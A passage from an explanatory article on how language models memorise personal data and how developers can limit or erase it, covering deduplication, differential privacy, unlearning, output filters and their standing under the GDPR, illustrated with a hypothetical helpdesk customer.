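| 64 | 8,000 | 131 |
| 128 | 8,000 | 248 |

No passage that appeared fewer than eight times in the training data yielded even 50 tokens of verbatim text. Removing duplicates should therefore prevent most long verbatim copying. The experiment is weaker evidence about an address, which is only about six tokens long and might be memorised after fewer repetitions.

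The usual way to remove duplicates is to look for long strings that two documents share and delete one copy. Saha and Sinha point out that near-duplicates are much harder to handle. In helpdesk data, the method would catch quoted e-mails. Each e-mail in a thread usually quotes the earlier ones, so Anna's first message may appear five times in one ticket. The method would probably miss her signature. If the software only looks for shared strings of 50 tokens or more, a 20-token signature with her telephone number would remain under every message she sent.

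Filtering and deduplication complement each other. If the name-recognition software misses Anna's address once but removes it everywhere else, the model trains on one copy instead of six. Both methods are widely available and cost little compared with training. A controller that used neither on personal data would struggle to argue that it had considered the state of the art. Neither offers a guarantee, though, and a developer that discovers a missed record after training has to retrain the model to benefit from removing it.

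### Invented training data

The company could also fine-tune on invented complaints instead of real tickets. The EDPB recommends synthetic data but gives no figures for how much it reduces memorisation.

The effect depends on where the invented text comes from. Complaints based on manuals contain nothing from Anna. If a language model rewrites real tickets, it may carry over her street or an unusual detail of her case, so the rewritten tickets need the same checks as the originals. Invented tickets are also likely to be too tidy. Real customers report faults that no manual mentions, and an assistant needs training on those faults most.

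### Skipping some tokens

Training normally rewards the model for predicting every token in a text. A method introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) leaves some tokens out of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{n} G_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $G_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually sends the rest of the text in another direction.

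Training must skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs, or the model would learn them on the next pass. The Apertus developers therefore used a calculation on the 50 preceding tokens to decide whether to skip a token, since the result is the same whenever those 50 tokens are the same. About 2% of all tokens were skipped.

Apertus's developers tested the method with book passages that they had put into the training data up to 128 times. When prompted with the beginning of a passage, neither the model with 8 billion weights nor the one with 70 billion reproduced the rest, on average, any better than it did for a passage absent from its training data. Xu and colleagues' model had reproduced about half of the passages repeated 128 times. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Apertus's passages were spread among 15 trillion tokens instead of 83 billion. *Democratizing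 AI* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, in which skipping half the tokens while continuing to train models of 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia reduced exact reproduction to about the level of unseen text.

The Apertus models recited most of the text in 22 of 10,672 test passages. All 22 came from famous texts, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, that appear on the web in many slightly different versions. A different line break changes which tokens are skipped during training, so the models can learn a token from one version even if it is skipped in another.

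That weakness is serious for personal data. At a rate of 2%, the chance that no gap falls in a 500-token passage is about 0.004%, but for a six-token address it is 89%. Anna's address follows different text in each of her three tickets, so the gaps fall in different places and the model is almost certainly trained on every token of it at least once. The method is therefore a good safeguard against reciting books and long letters but does little to stop a model giving out contact details. The Apertus developers have published their code, so a developer of a new model could use the method today.

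When fine-tuning, the company can choose which text to leave out of the loss. It could exclude customers' messages and train the model only to predict its staff's replies. The model would then not be trained to predict Anna's messages, but it could still memorise her address if staff repeated it in a reply.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except for one record, and a training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

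$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means the procedure gives almost the same results with or without the record. The other parameter, $\delta$ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Developers usually achieve this with two changes to the training loop. First, the software calculates the gradient for each record separately and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, which engineers call clipping. Then it adds random noise to the sum:

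$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$, $L$ the number of records in the step and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. Suppose Anna's ticket is so unusual that it would move the weights 30 times as far as the limit allows. Clipping cuts its influence to the limit, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether the ticket was there.

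Unlike a passed attack test, the inequality holds for anything that anyone later does with the weights, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### VaultGemma

The most ambitious public attempt to train a language model this way from the start is Google's VaultGemma, an openly released model with a billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens they had used for an ordinary model, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

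Researchers tested the model for memorisation by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. All the earlier and later Gemma models trained without differential privacy produced some. By the usual statistical bound, finding no matches in a million samples still allows a rate of up to three in a million. If the samples were representative, that would be up to about 38,000 of the nearly 13 billion training sequences. The test also looked only for 50-token passages, so it could miss shorter personal data such as telephone numbers.

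This reduced the model's quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests for this model, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest GPT-2 model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

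Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at about five years of progress. It is widest for general knowledge, as expected, because the method suppresses information that appears in few records.

The model also makes unsupported claims about what it failed to learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by having them write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. On topics in AI, Wikipedia supported 43% of VaultGemma's claims and 52% of Gemma 3's. On science topics, the figures were 40% and 50%. VaultGemma's science result was level with GPT-2's, although GPT-2 was not trained on the articles. The paper did not test claims about private individuals. If the result also holds for them, a developer that uses differential privacy to protect confidentiality may find it harder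 to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

Google does not seem to have published a larger successor to VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. Whiteout did the same in October, and considered it improbable that mainstream developers would adopt private training. Private training of a whole base model is therefore still close to research on the EDPB's scale. A regulator could hardly expect it of every developer, though a company that only needs a small model to sort complaints might find VaultGemma good enough.

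### A person who appears in ten sequences

The differential privacy guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person. With $\varepsilon = 2$, and leaving $\delta$ aside, adding or removing one sequence changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If ten sequences mention Anna, the limits multiply, so the combined $\varepsilon$ is 20 and the factor can be as large as $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

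An attacker using a model that was not trained on Anna's data would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing her eight-digit telephone number and, if her street has 100 houses, a 1% chance of guessing her house number. The table shows how far those chances can rise under the guarantee when her data is in the training set.

| Sequences with the information | Maximum factor | Telephone number | House number |
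|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7 in 100 million | 7.4% |
| 3 | 403 | 4 in a million | No limit |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2 in 10,000 | No limit |
| 10 | 485 million | No limit | No limit |

Three sequences containing a person's data are enough to leave her house number unprotected, and ten are enough for her telephone number. Repeating a document in the training data has the same effect. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. A person who appears in only one document sampled seven times could therefore have a total $\varepsilon$ of 14, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 million.

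These are upper limits on leakage, and the actual amount may be far lower. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At $\varepsilon = 13$ for each occurrence, the noise kept the model from learning any of them, even those it had seen 900 times. By the arithmetic above, the guarantee for 900 occurrences is worthless. The model was small, there were only five facts at each level of repetition, and nobody tried to attack the model. But the result suggests that private training protects people better than can be formally guaranteed.

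The EDPB's anonymity test applies to every person in the training data, so a developer can't rely on $\varepsilon = 2$ alone to show that the risk is insignificant for someone whose details appear on dozens of pages. It would also need to remove duplicates before training and run attack tests afterwards. In principle, it could protect each person rather than each sequence, but with scraped text nobody knows which of the 13 billion sequences are about the same person.

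### Why fine-tuning leaks more

A company that fine-tunes a model usually has little data and trains on it several times. If training makes five passes over Anna's three tickets, the model is trained on her address 15 times, and the adapter has plenty of capacity to store it. Her tickets also make up about one part in 17,000 of the dataset, whereas a single forum post makes up a far smaller share of a base model's training text.

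Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, used membership inference to measure leakage. They fine-tuned a model with a billion weights and tested how well an attacker could tell records in the fine-tuning data from similar ones outside it. A score of 1 means the attack always ranks a record from the data above one from outside, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They varied which part of the model they trained, the level of privacy, and whether the fine-tuning text resembled the base model's training data.

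| What they trained | Familiar text: no privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Unfamiliar text: no privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Prefix (trained vectors placed before the text) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
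| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

An adapter gave almost no protection without differential privacy, but LoRA trained with differential privacy was among the safest options in most columns of the results table. Familiar text, such as e-mails from the Enron archive, generally leaked more than unfamiliar text, such as German Wikipedia articles. Support tickets probably count as familiar because they are written in everyday language.

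These figures come from a strong attack that needs the model's exact probabilities and a second model trained on similar data, which the company could build but a stranger probably couldn't. Marek and colleagues also tried a weaker version that compares the adapted model only with the public base model. On the Enron e-mails with LoRA, it still scored 0.97 without differential privacy, but only 0.55 at $\varepsilon = 8$. In Anna's case, even a successful attack would reveal only that she once complained about a coffee machine.

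### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Private fine-tuning is closer to practical use than private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes an open library from Google that provides the components for clipping and noise. Google has used it internally to fine-tune models with billions of weights, and other developers can adapt its examples to the Gemma models. A large company that fine-tunes an open model on sensitive records without such a tool should therefore be ready to explain why. A small company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service may be unable to use private fine-tuning, since, as Marek and colleagues point out, the services for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini do not offer it.

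A private adapter protects only the fine-tuning data. Whatever the base model had memorised about Anna before the company downloaded it stays there.

The coffee-machine company has one advantage over Google because every ticket has a customer number. Its software can combine all of Anna's tickets into one record and clip their combined contribution. Then $\varepsilon$ applies to her rather than to each ticket, and it no longer has to be multiplied over several records, except where another customer's ticket mentions her.

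The main problem is the size of the dataset. Each step of VaultGemma's training averaged the noise over about 518,000 sequences. If the company uses 1,000 tickets per step with the same noise setting, the noise in the average is about 518 times as large. Ramesh and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-J on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that the base model could not have known, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$, the latter no better than before fine-tuning.

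The privately trained models often predicted the wording of the articles better than the ordinary one, but got more facts wrong. That could be an acceptable trade for a support assistant, because the company mainly wants the adapter to learn a polite tone and the order of questions its staff ask. A part number that appears in two tickets should be in a manual anyway. A company could also use a privately trained model to write synthetic tickets for further training, and the privacy guarantee would still hold because it covers everything the model produces.

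### One adapter per customer

If the company trained a separate adapter for each customer and loaded it only when that customer logged in, the model would never use Anna's adapter to answer another customer's question. The storage is manageable, since an adapter with 6.6 million weights takes about 13 megabytes at two bytes per weight, and 30,000 of them would need about 400 gigabytes.

In other respects this is a bad design for personal data. Anna's three tickets contain about 600 tokens, so her adapter has 11,000 weights per token, and there are no other customers' tickets to dilute hers. The adapter would exist to hold information about her, so it would fail the EDPB's anonymity test without further examination, as a voice model does. If the login system made a mistake, a stranger could be talking to a model fine-tuned only on Anna's tickets. The approach makes more sense for large business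 clients. A hotel chain with 400 machines may have thousands of tickets, and it would mainly want to keep its technical problems from its competitors.

### Keeping customers' data in a store

The company could also leave personal data out of the model's weights and retrieve it when needed. When Anna logs in and asks about her repair, ordinary software fetches her record from the customer database and adds it to the prompt. Her address is then available for that answer but is not stored in the weights. For general questions about leaks, the software searches a store of manuals and cleaned tickets.

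This moves the risk to other parts of the system. A faulty access rule could put Anna's record into another customer's prompt, the logs may keep a copy, and the store's vectors can reveal text if somebody steals them. But these are familiar database security problems. An engineer can find and correct a faulty access rule, while there is not yet a comparable way to correct a model's weights.

For the company's assistant, the options compare as follows:

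| Option | What the new weights may hold about Anna | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the tickets as they are | Name, address, telephone number and complaints | Highest leakage, and hard to justify |
| Fine-tune on cleaned tickets without duplicates | Details the software missed | No guarantee |
| Add differential privacy for each customer | Very little, with a provable limit | Rare facts lost, more errors, needs expertise |
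| Fine-tune on invented tickets based on manuals | Nothing from her tickets | Misses unusual faults |
| One adapter per customer | Almost everything in her tickets | Strong memorisation, depends on a correct login |
| No fine-tuning, data in a store | Nothing | Needs strict access control, less control over tone |

The company should start with the last option. Article 25(2) allows the company to process only the personal data necessary for each purpose, and an assistant that can look up Anna's address does not need to learn it in training. If the tone of the answers is then wrong, the company can fine-tune on cleaned or invented tickets and test the adapter before using it. Differential privacy is worth the trouble when removing everything that might identify people would leave little to learn from, as with therapists' notes or medical letters.

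## Erasing a person from trained weights

If the coffee-machine company did fine-tune on its unedited tickets, and the adapter now completes Anna's address, the adapter fails the EDPB's anonymity test. Her right to erasure therefore covers the adapter as well as the ticket files.

Article 17 entitles Anna to erasure if the data is no longer needed, she withdraws consent, the processing is unlawful, she successfully objects under Article 21, another law requires deletion, or an online service collected the data from her as a child. The company probably relied on its legitimate interests, so Anna would object for reasons specific to her situation. The company would then have to stop processing her data unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

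The exceptions cover processing that is necessary for freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. If Anna sues over the leak, the company can keep her tickets for the lawsuit, but the exception for legal claims doesn't justify running an assistant that recites her address.

The company could retrain the adapter without her tickets, retrain only part of it, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights unchanged and filter the answers.

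### Training again without her tickets

The most thorough response is to delete Anna's three tickets from the training file, discard the adapter and train a new one. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, Shrishak (2025) considers this an effective way to implement erasure. The new adapter is trained without her tickets, so its weights can't contain anything from them.

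The cost depends on what the company has to retrain. Five passes over 10 million tokens of tickets means processing 50 million tokens. If that takes two hours on one processor, the company can easily afford it. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 300,000 times as many. By simple proportion, one pass over those tokens with the smaller Llama 3 model would take 600,000 processor-hours, or 25 days on 1,000 processors. Larger models need more processor-hours, and *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) says retraining a large model may cost millions of dollars and take weeks of work.

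The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) accepts periodic retraining that deals with several requests together, so a developer doesn't have to retrain for each one. A controller can extend the GDPR's one-month deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests, though even three months is short for a developer of base models. If the company trained a new adapter every month, it would use about 24 processor-hours a year and could normally meet the one-month deadline.

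Retraining also requires some preparation, and Article 25 applies to that preparation. The company must still have everyone else's tickets, cleaned and in order, and must have kept the base model separate from the adapter. It must also start from the base model each time, because if it continued training last month's adapter on new tickets, Anna's influence would carry over from one version to the next. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models that learn continuously, where one request can affect every later version.

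Keeping training data so that a model can be retrained conflicts with storage limitation, and the CNIL doesn't always require it. A controller that cannot identify the people in its training data need not keep the data solely for that purpose. The coffee-machine company can identify its customers, so it can't use that argument.

### Retraining one slice

Sharded training reduces the work by limiting how far each record's influence spreads. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in 2019. Shrishak explains the procedure:

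1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, so that each record is in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each part. The system combines the models' results when someone uses it.
3. When an erasure request arrives, the developer deletes the record and retrains only the model that learned from it.

The developer can also feed each part to its model in stages and save a copy of the model after each stage. To delete a record, the developer then retrains from the last copy saved before that record was added.

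With 20 equal slices, deleting one record means retraining one slice, or 5% of the total. If people's records are spread at random, the expected share of slices that $k$ deletions affect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^k.$$

| Records to delete | Slices to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Slicing therefore saves little when a developer handles requests in batches, avoiding only 8% of the work for a batch of 50. It saves far more when the developer must handle each request immediately, since 50 separate requests would take the equivalent of 2.5 full training runs instead of 50.

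The company could improve on these figures by dividing the tickets by customer, so that all three of Anna's are in one slice. Shrishak also suggests putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted into a single slice. At the extreme, the company would have one adapter per customer. That design memorises too much, but it makes erasure simple, because deleting Anna's adapter deletes everything learned from her tickets during the company's training.

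The main disadvantage is lower quality, because each of the 20 adapters would learn from only 2,500 tickets. Combining them is also awkward in a chatbot, which would have to merge their predictions for every token, using roughly 20 times the computation. A program that sorts complaints needs only one vote from each model per complaint. Shrishak adds that deletion can make a model less accurate for minorities, because real datasets are unbalanced and some groups request deletion more often than others.

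Sharded training also has to be in place from the start. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it can't be added to a finished model such as Llama 3. A base-model developer that trained without it can't use it when the first erasure request arrives. Erasure through sharded training has as good a legal standing as full retraining, because no remaining weight has learned from the deleted record.

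### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) gives a formal standard, which resembles differential privacy. If $R$ is a model retrained without the data and $U$ is the adjusted model, then for every set $B$ of possible models

$$\Pr[U \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in B] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in B] + \delta.$$

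Unlearning is exact if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, and approximate otherwise. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with a proof of unlearning are for models simpler than text generators. Developers of language models mostly have to rely on tests instead.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs the training loop backwards on the text to be removed. Training had made "Lindenweg" more probable after "Anna Keller,", and gradient ascent makes it less probable. Since this can easily damage the model's other abilities, many methods also train on text that the model should keep:

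$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second aim counts. Without it, the model might become worse at all sentences about sending pumps to customers.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys more refined methods. One, NPO, trains the model against an unwanted sentence less strongly as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Another, RMU, makes the model's internal response to unwanted text close to random while keeping its response to other text the same.

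These methods need little computing power. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) ran gradient ascent on an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model, and the results settled after eight minutes on a consumer graphics card. But the company needs Anna's text to calculate the adjustment, so it has to adjust the weights before it deletes her tickets.

### How researchers test removal

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped this research. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on them, try to remove some of them from it, and compare the result with a model never trained on those. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests separately whether a model repeats the text and whether it can still answer questions about the content.

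On TOFU, NPO balanced forgetting and usefulness better than gradient ascent. But the ranking of methods depends on how researchers calculate the score. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method strongly suppressed the unwanted facts but scored poorly on privacy, because its behaviour had moved too far from that of a model never trained on them. If the adapter gives "Lindenweg" an unusually low probability after "Anna Keller,", an attacker can guess that somebody removed it.

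Scores have risen a good deal since then. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.970 out of 1 on TOFU's smallest removal task, using a model with 3 billion weights. Gradient ascent scored 0.587 and NPO 0.640. The score combines how well the model forgets the chosen facts and how well it keeps the others, and a language model judged the answers. The task is easier than Anna's case in one respect, because the researchers know exactly which examples taught the model each fact, while a base-model developer may not know how many web pages mention her.

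Shrishak doubts some of the usual tests of deletion. Researchers often use membership inference and count the removal as a success if the attack does no better than guessing. But a well-built model may resist that attack even before any data is removed. Shrishak also points out that training on entirely different data can produce similar weights, so a resemblance to a retrained model does not prove deletion.

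### When removed data comes back

A person's data may disappear from a model's answers and return after ordinary maintenance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers remove a set of information from a model, train the model again on part of that information, and check whether the rest returns. In a 2024 study the paper cites, more than 88% of the removed knowledge was recoverable.

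Such tests need a control, because any model improves when it trains on relevant text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same extra training to a model that never saw the removed data. If the model that was meant to forget the data learns it faster than the control does, it probably retained some of it. BLADE's strong result also weakened after one pass over the removed text, but without this control it is unclear how much the model had retained and how much it relearned.

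*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless text without the removed content can also bring that content back, and attributes this largely to similar sentence structure. This is a serious problem for a helpdesk. If the company removes "Please send the new pump to Anna Keller" and then trains on hundreds of sentences that begin "Please send the new pump to", it may restore the pattern it had suppressed.

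Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits each to make the model smaller and faster. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that this rounding can cancel a small adjustment. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the compressed model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3.

Khan and Sohel measured this on TOFU with an 8-billion-weight model and an adapter. The table shows accuracy on the removed facts for the four existing methods that had removed them.

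| Method | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Methods that had removed almost nothing scored about 60%, so compression restored only part of the knowledge. The researchers simulated the rounding on the adapter, but did not find the same recovery when they first merged the adapter into the base model. Their reassuring result for 8-bit compression is hard to trust, because accuracy on the facts meant to be removed fell to zero even for methods that hadn't worked at full precision.

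They also designed a method that resists 4-bit compression. It kept accuracy on the removed facts below 5%, but accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep also fell to about 5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for its method on MUSE, a benchmark where lower scores mean the model remembers less. After 4-bit compression, the score for repeating news text rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowing its content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. For books, the repetition score hardly changed and the knowledge score fell. Removal can therefore survive compression, but a developer has to test the version that customers use and retest it after each update.

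This makes approximate unlearning legally uncertain. Shrishak describes it as reducing the estimated influence of data without deleting the data. The CNIL names retraining and filters as today's two main techniques, but it allows other effective methods and expects controllers to keep up as techniques improve. The company can retrain its adapter in two hours, which is safer and easier to prove than approximate unlearning. Approximate unlearning is more relevant to base-model developers, who might use it while Anna waits for the next full training run.

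### What a removal can reveal

Someone who queries a model before and after a removal can compare the answers and work out what changed. Graßhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which such comparisons made membership inference more successful, and others that reconstructed the removed data. Exact methods are also vulnerable, because the difference between the two models reveals the data. If Anna's former partner notices that the assistant has stopped completing her address, he learns that she asked to be forgotten, and he can get her address from the old answer.

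Removing one person's data can also expose somebody else's. For *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the training records most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained their image classifiers. Other records, previously safe, then became vulnerable. How much a record stands out depends on the rest of the data. If Anna and a neighbour are the only customers in Lindenweg, deleting Anna's tickets leaves the neighbour's as the only ones that mention the street.

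The experiment did not involve language models or recover addresses, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a helpdesk. But it undermines the assumption that each deletion makes everyone safer. After retraining, the company should repeat its extraction tests for the remaining customers. It can also process several deletion requests together, so that comparing the model before and after retraining reveals less.

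### Filters on the answers

An output filter leaves the weights unchanged and checks each answer before the customer sees it. A simple filter uses a list of blocked names. A more general one replaces any addresses and telephone numbers it recognises. Either kind adds little cost, and the company can install it the day Anna writes.

The CNIL prefers output filters based on general rules to filters based on lists of people who have exercised their rights. A list is sensitive because it records who wanted to be forgotten, and an unexplained refusal to discuss Anna Keller, for example, may reveal that she is on it. Filtering by name may also block information about other people with the same name. A support assistant seldom needs to write out an address it learned in training, so the company could block all such addresses.

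Filters are easier to evade than deletion. Someone might get around a filter by asking who lives at Lindenweg 14, or by asking for the answer with a hyphen between the letters. Shrishak warns that such measures are easy to circumvent, especially for users who have the weights. The CNIL accepts filters only if the controller demonstrates that they are effective and robust.

Bogen and colleagues argue that research on unlearning has confused two aims: removal, which ends the influence of certain training data on the weights, and suppression, which keeps certain information out of the model's outputs. They count most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including those that alter the weights, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the data's influence has gone.

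A developer can remove a person's data from a model's weights or stop the model from outputting information about that person, but doing one does not achieve the other. A filter can stop the assistant from giving out Anna's telephone number while the number remains in the adapter. A model retrained without her data might still produce her number by combining patterns learned from other numbers. If a user supplies enough details about her, it might also infer something about her health from data on similar people.

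A medical experiment in Xu and colleagues' survey illustrates the second case. Researchers removed 100 question-and-answer items from a model and its searchable memory. Searches no longer found the items, and membership inference became less successful, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly. The removal may still have worked, because medical facts follow from many other sources. Anna's house number is much harder to infer, so if the model keeps giving it after a removal, something about her has probably remained.

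Anna may have both aims. Retraining the adapter may not keep her address out of every answer, because the base model could have memorised it from the coffee forum. The company can fulfil its duty for the adapter by retraining it, and it can use a filter for the base model, whose weights it may be unable to correct.

### Whether blocking an answer is erasure

In DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), Germany's data protection authorities say that filters do not generally amount to erasure under Article 17, because the data that led to an answer may still be available to the model. They add that filters can still help protect the people concerned. A leaflet on the website of BLM, Bavaria's media regulator, goes further and treats filtering as never amounting to erasure.

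Graßhoff and colleagues report that Juliussen, Rui and Johansen concluded in 2023 that a person can demand full retraining, on the grounds that only full retraining has a theoretical guarantee. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure.

To decide whether a remedy is proportionate, the CNIL weighs how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do against the remedy's cost and feasibility. In one example, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a language model that accurately describes his public role. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the controller must in principle offer a solution. If retraining would be disproportionate, even temporarily, the controller should use a robust filter instead.

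The CNIL derives this balance largely from the right to object, which a controller can override with compelling legitimate grounds. That reasoning works if Anna objects to processing based on legitimate interests, but it is weaker if she withdraws her consent or the training was unlawful, because Article 17 contains no such balance in those cases. The controller would have to argue more generally from its freedom to conduct a business.

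The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) argues that nobody can delete data from a language model after training, and that blocking answers protects people effectively. It compares blocking to the removal of search results under the Court of Justice's rulings. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The court held that Google could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper lawfully kept the pages online.

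Google didn't have to delete the page from its index, so people could still find it with other search terms. The court accepted a remedy that dealt with the most harmful route to the information and left others open. Stopping a chatbot from answering questions about a named person is a similar remedy.

But the newspaper had its own reasons to keep the page, including press freedom, and the public could have an interest in finding it. Nobody has a comparable interest in Anna's support tickets, which were never public. Google also controls its search results, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't control what other people's copies produce. The comparison therefore fits a hosted chatbot that learned from public web pages far better than the company's adapter or an open model.

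The GDPR uses a separate term, restriction of processing, for making data unavailable without deleting it. Article 18 lets a person demand restriction in certain situations, and Recital 67 mentions making data unavailable to users as one method. A filter that blocks access to personal data resembles restriction more than erasure. If blocking access were always erasure, there would be little need for a separate right to restriction.

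The DSK's reading of the law is therefore more convincing. A filter is a safeguard, and sometimes the most a controller can reasonably provide, but it doesn't erase anything from the weights. Regulators may still accept a filter for a base model that would cost millions to retrain, but they have much less reason to accept one for an adapter that takes two hours to retrain. The Omnibus proposal would explicitly allow blocking in some cases, but only for leftover sensitive data.

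Controllers could also avoid the question by claiming they can't find Anna in the model. The CNIL accepts that this will often be true today, and Article 11 then limits her rights unless she supplies information that identifies her. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of Article 11 could become a dangerous loophole. The claim doesn't help the coffee-machine company, which knows which three tickets are hers and can check whether the adapter completes them.

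### Copies in other hands

A developer's duties to other holders of its model depend on how it distributed the weights:

- **It runs the model on its own servers.** It has to update only its own copies, including old versions and backups that it might restore.
- **It gave the model to particular customers.** Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL also expects it to supply an updated version and, if necessary, require customers by contract to use it.
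- **It published the model.** Under Article 17(2), it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person has requested erasure, considering the available technology and the cost.

The last duty is only to inform the other businesses that hold copies of the model, and each must then decide what its own duties are. This hardly works for popular models. Graßhoff and colleagues note, for example, that people have downloaded Llama more than a billion times. Many people then fine-tune a model, combine it with others and pass it on. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derived versions "models in the dark" because neither Anna nor the original developer knows that they exist.

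A developer can prepare for this before release by registering business users, publishing a list of model versions, or building in a check for updates, as software companies do. Registration collects more personal data, and an update check doesn't reach users who disable it. These measures would still reach more people than a notice on a website that few people revisit after downloading the file.

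Installing an update may also take work, because an adapter adjusts one particular set of base weights. The coffee-machine company would have to test its adapter with the new base model and perhaps retrain it. An update also lets anyone who has kept the old weights compare the two versions. In research that Xu and colleagues cite, such comparisons revealed what had been removed.

### Deleting the whole model

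European regulators can order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if that is proportionate, but they do not seem to have used this power against a large language model. The US Federal Trade Commission has obtained such deletions under American law. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, and a 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from children's data that the company had collected unlawfully.

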